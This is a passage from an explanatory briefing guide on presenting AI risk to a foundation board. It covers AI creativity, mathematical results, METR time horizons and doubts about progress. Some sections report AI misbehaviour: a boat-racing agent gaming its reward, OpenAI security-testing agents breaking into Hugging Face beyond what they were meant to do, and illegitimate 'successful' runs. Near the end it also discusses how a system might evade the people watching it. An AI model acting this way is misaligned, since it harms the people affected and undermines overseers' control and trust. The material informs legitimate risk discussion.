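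Reading this aloud takes around 45 seconds of the ten minutes available. The contrary finding is an imperfect match because the forecasters were asked only about extinction and answered before ChatGPT came out, so the paragraph gives the outcome and the year. If the board cares more about priorities than probabilities, the staff member could instead use the University College London survey, in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

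If time runs short, the response rate can go into a handout. The briefing should still include the loss of human power and the spread of answers, because without them the board would again hear that experts say there is a 5% chance AI kills everyone.

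## The belief that AI cannot be creative

Survey figures, however well worded, will not move the board member who thinks AI only rearranges what people wrote. On that view, the experts are worrying about an elaborate photocopier. Before answering, the staff member should find out what the board member means, because "AI can't be creative" can stand for at least four claims:

- Machines only do what people tell them to do.
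- AI systems only recombine their training data.
- They have no intentions or feelings, so nothing they make is truly creative.
- Their work is dull.

A good answer to one of these objections may not address the others. A new mathematical proof by an AI is evidence against the claim about training data, but it doesn't address the claim about feelings. It also doesn't answer someone who has just heard a bland AI-written speech, who is right that the speech was bland.

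### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The first claim is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a form it could use.

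Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied to this belief in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the doubt about whether a machine can do anything really new also applied to people, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from what their teachers taught them. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, reporting that machines often surprised him because he predicted hastily what they would do and got it wrong. People who write down a set of rules do not see everything that follows from them.

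The reply about surprise is weaker than it looks, because surprise may only show that the observer was careless. Turing's remarks on machines that learn are more useful. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what went on inside it, which fairly describes today's developers. Lovelace's claim is still true in one sense, since people write the training program and choose what it rewards, but that doesn't mean they know what the trained system will do.

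### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the whole world or only to the person who has it, as when a child works out a fact that mathematicians already know. She described three ways of reaching such ideas.

**Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. **Exploring** finds something that an accepted set of rules allows but nobody had noticed, such as a strong new chess opening. **Transforming** changes the rules so that people can have ideas that made no sense before, as some composers did when they stopped writing music in any key.

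Someone who says that AI only recombines its data grants it one kind of creativity. How serious the claim is also depends on the size of the pieces. Every English novel recombines the same 26 letters, and most proofs recombine known steps. If the pieces are whole passages or finished ideas, the claim is serious, and it is sometimes true. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got an early OpenAI model to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word. Looking for valuable results that were not in the data would test whether copying explains everything.

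No such result will satisfy someone who objects that AI lacks intention or feeling. Turing knew this objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody can be sure anyone else thinks. Boden believed that computers could produce work that looks creative. She thought that whether they could *really* be creative was partly a moral decision about how to regard them, which no experiment would settle.

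The staff member can leave that question open, because the risk depends on what a system can do, and a board can assess that without knowing whether the system has an inner life. A satnav, for example, can fill a narrow lane with lorries without wanting to.

### How a trained model produces something new

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each from many that its training has made probable. With only ten reasonable choices for each word, it can write 10²⁰ different twenty-word sentences, far more than people have ever written. New sentences are therefore easy to produce, but nearly all are worthless. Producing something both new and valuable usually takes four steps.

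1. The model generates many candidates, such as possible proofs or programs.
2. Something tests them. A program can run, a proof checker can look for a gap, and a game has a winner.
3. The system discards the failures and uses the successes as a starting point for more candidates.
4. In training, developers reward the attempts that passed. The model's internal connections change so that similar attempts become more likely, and it starts the next problem with better guesses.

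The model starts with habits learned from human text. After many rounds of the fourth step, its habits also come partly from its own successes, and the test determines how they develop.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that shows the first three steps in a simple form. One of its problems resembles the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that match or differ in the right way. The problem is to lay out as many cards as possible without any such trio among them. For a version with eight features on each card, the largest known layout had 496 cards. A language model wrote short programs for choosing cards, another program scored them, and the best went back to the model as examples to improve on. After roughly a million attempts, the system found a layout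 of 512 cards, which it could not have copied because nobody had found one before.

A little arithmetic shows why the test matters so much. Suppose one attempt in a thousand solves a problem. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

which is 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99% for five thousand. A model that nearly always fails can therefore succeed almost every time, provided that something reliably picks out the success. Now suppose the test wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. Out of a thousand attempts, about one good answer and ten bad ones will pass, so an answer that passes has only a one in eleven chance of being right. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the good and bad answers that pass increase together.

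The method's main weakness is that there is no quick, reliable test for a good novel, a sound corporate strategy or a wise foreign policy. Developers can reward a model for answers that people rate highly, but it then learns to produce what raters like, which may not be what is good. Doubts about AI creativity are much better founded for this sort of work than for mathematics.

### A move in Go and a test of research ideas

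The standard example is a move in Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

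The following year, DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, only on games against itself, and it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. A determined sceptic could still argue that AlphaGo's move derived distantly from something a person once played, because AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, but AlphaGo Zero had no human games to draw on. In Boden's terms both systems were exploring, because the rules of Go never changed. They also had a perfect test, since every game has a winner.

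Research ideas have no such test, and the evidence about them is less favourable to AI. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to write a proposal for a new project, and had an AI system write proposals on the same topics. Another group of specialists, who did not know which proposals were the AI's, gave the AI's an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. They thought the AI's ideas slightly less feasible. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, because most had thought of their idea on the spot and considered it about average for them.

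In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested the ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. When specialists rated the papers blind, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

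A briefer who quotes only the first study will mislead the board, because the AI's proposals did well when judged on paper but worse when carried out, which is a stronger test. Both studies used a model from 2024, so they are better evidence about the gap between plausible ideas and good ones than about what current systems can do.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, the evidence has changed a great deal within a few months. The best-known result is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their pattern to a mathematical function and made a conjecture about that function. Mathematicians tried for more than 160 years to prove him right (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

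On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof. Anthropic has an interest in impressive results, so it matters that outsiders ran the checks. Rubinstein, who was one of them, also explained in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) why the statements in the code mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

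Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler, related problem whose solution they could imitate, and Claude then worked out much of the rest, partly using areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. People are still working to understand the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, which still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 1 December, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) described hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof.

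OpenAI had published a much broader set of results the month before, which is harder to dismiss as a fluke than a single famous result. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers, all by an unreleased model, covered 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

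None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 did. A briefer should be careful with the phrase "checked in Lean". *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, explains that the computer checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement they wanted. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem (no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for higher powers) that looks right but is false, because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. The post sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

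Even specialists with reservations about how AI companies behave acknowledge AI's mathematical ability. Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, who are experts in computer-checked proof, worry that a rush to convert all of mathematics into code could do lasting damage. But they write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

### What was new in one result

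A result from computer science answers the claim about recombination more directly than 17 million lines of code do. It is also easier to explain to a board, whose members can't see what is original about the code.

3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as much work. Over several decades, researchers had found only slight improvements, none of which lowered the exponent of 2. They came to assume that no method could, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems must be hard as well.

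*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves this assumption with a method that takes about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. On a list of a million numbers this saves about 1%, and the method's overheads would probably cancel that out, so it won't make computers faster in practice. The result matters because the assumption had looked like a law.

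The new idea concerns a different task, which shopping can illustrate. Imagine a huge number of shopping baskets and a huge number of shops, all selling the same short list of goods at different prices. A table could show what every basket would cost at every shop, but suppose someone needs only some of the entries.

One known method was to add up each required total separately, which repeats a lot of work. The other was to fill in the whole table by sharing calculations between entries, which wastes work on entries that nobody wants. The new method shares calculations only among the requested entries. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a simplified version, in which each step calculates a total by adding six results from a common pool and subtracting one correction of its own. The proof makes the pool large enough for each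 result in it to be used in at least 81 different totals.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a table problem of this kind in order to argue that the table problem must be hard, because 3SUM was. Once the table problem turned out to be easier than they thought, the same translation made 3SUM easier too.

Claude discovered this method. An Anthropic employee had set an internal model to work on open problems in cryptography. One task was to check and improve constructions that relied on a related problem being hard, but the model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens, or very roughly 12 million words. Anthropic then showed the method to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences.

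A doubter can correctly point out that the discovery builds on old work. The method modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a formula from 1981. In Boden's terms, the discovery looks more like combining and exploring than transforming. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. If this is mere recombination, then so is much of what leading researchers do, and calling it that is no longer reassuring.

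### Protein design

In biology, laboratory tests can show whether an AI system's new designs work. Proteins are molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells, and many drugs work by attaching to one. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson, Juergens and colleagues trained a system on known protein structures and used it to design new ones to attach to chosen targets. About one in five worked when made and tested. Vázquez Torres and colleagues used the same system to design proteins that block toxins from snake venom, and reported in *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* (2025) that these protected mice from a lethal dose.

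The proteins do not exist in nature, so the system did not simply retrieve them. But most designs failed, and the researchers could identify the ones worth keeping only by making and measuring them. That takes a trained team weeks, whereas a computer can check many proofs within minutes. Progress that depends on laboratory tests should therefore be slower than progress in mathematics, even if the systems are just as inventive.

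### Sameness, selection and dull prose

Several findings support the doubter. One is that AI systems tend to repeat themselves and each other. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and better written, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But those stories were also more alike.

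Using a different model may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Si and colleagues had run into the same problem when generating research proposals. Of the 4,000 ideas their system produced on each topic, only about 5%, or 200, were distinct. Making many attempts is still useful, but much less so than the number of attempts suggests, because so many of the results are repeats.

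People also choose what the public hears about. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI published results for 372 of them, about 9%, and some of those are only partial. Nine per cent is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had not solved, but a board that hears only about the successes will think the system solves whatever it is given.

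With earlier results, a critic could reasonably ask whether AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way, because people had for decades named it as the result to watch for. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of the view that advanced AI threatens human survival, making this point.

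The complaint about dullness also has some support, but the dullness may reflect how companies train their products more than what the technology can do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared how well AI models and professionally trained writers imitated well-known authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's version. Imitating a style well is different from inventing one, so the result is stronger evidence of polish than of originality.

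### What people think of work labelled as AI's

Opinions about AI's creativity also depend on whether people think AI was involved. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery showed people poems by famous poets and imitations by an older version of ChatGPT. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers told some readers that a person had written the poems, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing. Those told that an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of 14 qualities, whoever the real author was. Those told nothing preferred the AI's poems.

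That preference is weak evidence of talent. Porter and Machery suspect that the readers, few of whom knew much about poetry, liked the AI's poems because they were easier to understand. The effect of the label is better established. Horton, White and Iyengar found the same effect with pictures in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), even when people could not tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones. It is less clear whether people are biased against AI or in favor of humans. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline found that people rated advertising copy higher when they learned a human wrote it, but not lower when they learned an AI did.

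This is a reason for the staff member not to read the board an AI-written poem. A doubter who knows that an AI wrote it will probably rate it lower, and one who finds out afterwards may feel tricked. The 3SUM result takes longer to explain, but it is a better example because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

### Whether the danger depends on creativity

Even if the board member remains unconvinced that AI can be creative, much of the case for concern still holds, because many harms need only competence and scale. A fraudster benefits from a system that can write a thousand ordinary, believable messages in the victims' own languages. A government that wants to read everyone's correspondence needs patience more than imagination. Attackers often break into computers through flaws that the owners knew about but had not fixed. LEAP's forecasters also counted plain errors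 among the most likely causes of an AI disaster.

Sameness could make some of these harms worse. If thousands of organisations use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas the mistakes of different employees would partly cancel out.

Loss of control is different, because the usual argument that it could happen involves a system reaching its goal in a way nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a harmless example from a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained an AI system to get a high score, assuming that this would teach it to win races. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and none for finishing. The system found a lagoon where it could keep circling, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on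 average 20% higher than human players.

This is an uncomfortable answer to Lovelace. The system did exactly what people had told it to do, but they had told it the wrong thing. It needed no intention or feeling, and only a little exploration. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were far more capable, but they too had a task and pursued it in ways nobody had intended.

The more extreme scenarios require more creativity from AI. A system that evades determined human opponents for months would have to keep finding moves they had not prepared for, and a rapid acceleration of AI research would need a supply of new ideas. A board member who is sure that AI cannot have new ideas can reasonably rate these scenarios as less likely, so the evidence from mathematics is relevant even to a foundation with no interest in the subject.

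People disagree about how far that evidence applies to other tasks. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. The claim about testable tasks fits how these systems learn. Breaking into a computer is also easy to test, since an attempt either succeeds or fails. AI research is harder to test, because a researcher can measure whether a program runs faster but has no quick way to tell whether a line of research is worth a year of work.

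Deceiving or overpowering people is harder still to practise. A model can fail at a proof a thousand times without harming anyone, but a system that repeatedly tried to escape human control would probably alert someone long before it succeeded. This is a real reason to doubt the extreme scenarios, and a better one than the claim that machines can't be original. It would be weaker if a system could rehearse against a good simulation of the people and software watching it. It also depends on someone watching and acting on a failed attempt.

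If the doubter on the board raises creativity, the staff member could reply in three sentences:

In 2026 an AI system found a way to speed up a calculation that experts had believed nobody could speed up in that way, and a computer has checked the proof. These systems can therefore do more than rearrange what people wrote. They are much less reliable when there is no good test of the answer, and a lot of their writing is dull and repetitive. But fraud, cyberattacks and expensive mistakes don't require originality, so even people who doubt that AI is creative have good reason to take those risks seriously.

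## Other doubts about what AI can do

A briefer who prepares only to defend AI's abilities may be preparing for the wrong objection. In May 2023, many leading scientists signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and asked whether they agreed and why. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. The table gives the reasons they wrote down, and some gave more than one.

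| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about 17 people said AI was not capable of such harm, usually arguing that it has no consciousness or emotions. Many in the largest group objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so different wording might have drawn fewer such objections. Younger people were more likely to say other problems came first (43% of the younger half, compared with 28% of the older half).

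The participants were online volunteers with a median age of 30, and boards and ministries may have different doubts. Rethink Priorities also warns that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, in which case a good answer to the stated reasons won't change their minds.

The people who said "not yet" often treated AI's present weakness as reason enough. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". The complaint about Siri is fair, but "not yet" also assumes there will be time to prepare later. A foundation that starts funding research today may wait years for results, so its board needs some view of what AI will be able to do by then.

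### "It only predicts text"

This accurately describes a language model's initial training, which consists of repeatedly guessing the next piece of text. A careful doubter can add that this training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true.

A model that "only" predicts text may still have to do complex work to predict it well. The sum 4,817 × 362 has probably never appeared in any training text, so a model that continues it correctly, with 1,743,754, must have some way of calculating. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves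 changed to match. Othello is a simple game, though, and the result doesn't mean that a chatbot has an accurate picture of the economy.

A model's text can also cause actions, because developers connect models to software that carries out the commands in it. A line of text may send an email, transfer money or delete a database.

The doubter is still right that AI can write fluently and be wrong. The same process produces true and false sentences, so both sound equally sure. Later training that rewards correct answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An official who has learned to trust a colleague's confident, well-written memo therefore needs to judge AI writing differently.

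### "It makes elementary mistakes"

A trustee may have watched a chatbot invent a reference or miscount the letters in a word. Nobody would give a difficult job to a person who made those mistakes, so it may seem odd to the trustee to worry that the same chatbot could break into a bank's computer systems.

The reasoning works for people because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. AI abilities are grouped differently, and the odd failures often have a specific cause. For example, older chatbots could discuss a sonnet competently and then miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", because language models take in text in chunks that are often several letters long, not letter by letter.

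Researchers call this uneven performance "jagged". Tasks that look equally hard to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

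People are bad at guessing which tasks AI can do well. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced much better work. On a task that looked similar but was beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

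AI's abilities are still uneven. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a trial of six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" it a year earlier.

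An elementary mistake is therefore poor evidence that AI is weak at something else. The same limit applies to enthusiasts' examples, since a mathematical proof by an AI is little evidence that it could manage a hospital. A system that fails where nobody expects it to is also a hazard, particularly if its users have come to rely on it.

### "Progress will stall"

Many technologies have improved quickly and then levelled off. Airliners fly no faster now than they did in the 1960s. About three-quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, so it is reasonable to expect a plateau at some point. The best-known measure of whether one has begun comes from METR.

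METR works in three steps.

1. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times the ones who succeed. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can mark the results.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, typically six times.
3. METR fits a curve linking the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

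Here *t* is the human time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the measure also doesn't show how many jobs AI could replace or how likely a takeover is.

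*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It used a new set of tasks because the old one could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

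A board should also hear that "can finish" means "finishes half the time". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for early 2026 as 12 hours at 50% reliability and an hour and a half at 80%. Putting those two points into the formula gives a *k* of about 0.67, which would put the 99% horizon at 44 seconds. METR says it can't measure the 99% figure accurately, so this only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. A 50% success rate can be enough for a programmer who checks everything, but not for a bank that lets an agent make payments.

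### Why people misjudge doubling

Suppose AI can finish a one-hour task today, and the length of task it can finish doubles every six months. That length doubles four times in two years, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. In general, the length after *m* months is the starting length multiplied by 2 to the power *m* ÷ *d*, where *d* is the doubling time in months, so the result depends heavily on *d*.

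| Doubling time | Task length after two years, starting from one hour |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 hours |
| 7 months | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 16 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 100 hours |

Someone who saw one hour become two, and expected another hour every six months, would guess five hours instead of 16. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a rapidly rising series of numbers. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

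Lammers, Crusius and Gast had more success in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), conducted during the first weeks of the pandemic. Americans tended to think that cases were rising by equal amounts. Participants told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. Neither study was about AI, but a briefer can easily let the board work through the four doublings on paper.

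A forecaster who understands the arithmetic of doubling can still be wrong. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the prediction was much too low. Cotra had allowed for doubling, but the doubling got faster. METR's estimate was also very rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

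### What could break the trend

The opposite mistake is to assume the curve will continue for ever. Epidemics slow down when they run out of people to infect, and AI progress could also slow if any of several things it depends on runs out.

One doubt is whether AI companies can keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. While reinforcement learning uses a small part of a company's computing power, the company can expand it many times over by moving resources from elsewhere. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when task length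 was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

AI progress may also slow once it runs out of tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

Other doubts concern how AI capability is measured. In its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A speaker can therefore say "doubling several times a year" with more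 confidence than "a working week".

Increases by the same multiple may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, "improving exponentially" and "hitting a wall" both describe results on a particular scale, and no chart can show which is true of AI in general.

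Nobody can promise the board that the trend will continue. The evidence supports only the claim that progress on METR's tasks had not stalled by November 2026. Even if progress did stall, people could still use today's systems for fraud and cyberattacks, as they already do.

### "Companies exaggerate to sell"

AI companies and their leaders sometimes promote AI progress with unclear or self-reported evidence. In August 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, posted a chart under the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Its bars grew taller from 2023 to 2026, but it had no vertical axis. Novak (2026) complained in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* that readers could not tell what was growing. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

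The answer is to leave the companies' claims out of the briefing and use measurements from people who don't sell AI, such as those published by METR and Epoch AI. Outside tests can reveal a company's weaknesses even when it does well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed a rival from Anthropic in software. An advertisement could truthfully mention only the mathematics result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to promote, tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that AI could complete half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, though that result is now a year old.

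The doubters' best recent evidence comes from AI companies. OpenAI's second report on its research, published in November, showed that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used this and similar data from Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for the same models gave lengths 33 and 41 times longer.

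The task lengths in those extrapolations were converted from scores on an Epoch AI index, not measured by METR, and the conversion adds another source of error. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But a thirtyfold gap is too large to dismiss. A briefer who quotes the working-week figure should add that ordinary work is messier than the test and that AI does much worse on it.

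Outside bodies also depend on what companies let them see. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AI's abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A sceptical minister could fairly object that readers have to take that part on trust.

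### Live demonstrations

One successful demonstration is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do a particular task, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds or what it would do in a task nobody tried.

Whoever chooses the example has a lot of control over the impression it gives. If a system succeeds at a task one time in five, a presenter who tries it ten times in advance has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. Editing can give even more control. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to chat with someone about drawings and objects as it watched them. The company later told Bloomberg that it had used still images and written prompts.

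It is fairer to let the sceptical board member choose the tasks. A few days before the meeting, the staff member could ask them for five, agree what would count as success, run each one once and report every result. Five successes would be evidence that the system succeeds more than half the time on such tasks, because a system that succeeds only half the time would pass all five about 3% of the time. Two failures out of five would also be worth showing, since they give the board a more accurate picture than a polished success.

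The tasks should have answers the doubter can check. Otherwise the demonstration mostly tests whether the writing sounds convincing, which is where AI is most likely to mislead. The staff member should use a current model and not give it the foundation's confidential papers. One of the five tasks can be a trick question about counting letters, but a board that tries only such questions won't learn how well AI does other work.

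### When agents have misbehaved

OpenAI has published cases from 2026 in which its own agents misbehaved. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face. A board member can accept that these events happened without seeing a demonstration or believing any of the probabilities in the expert surveys.

They bear most directly on the belief that AI will stay under our control because people program it. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote, "It will only do as programed". OpenAI's agents broke into another company, though nobody had programmed them to. Routine testing also turns up smaller misbehaviour. Metavert reports that when METR's reviewers checked apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% of the runs illegitimate.

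A doubter might suspect that stories about unruly agents are another way to advertise how powerful the agents are. In this case the publicity also brought OpenAI questions from a US senator, which would be a serious drawback if the aim was advertising.

The cases have other weaknesses as evidence. A company decides which ones to publish, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many agents ran without incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on security tests, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems. The attack shows that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but it does not show that people could not have stopped them.

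## Which ways of framing AI risk change minds

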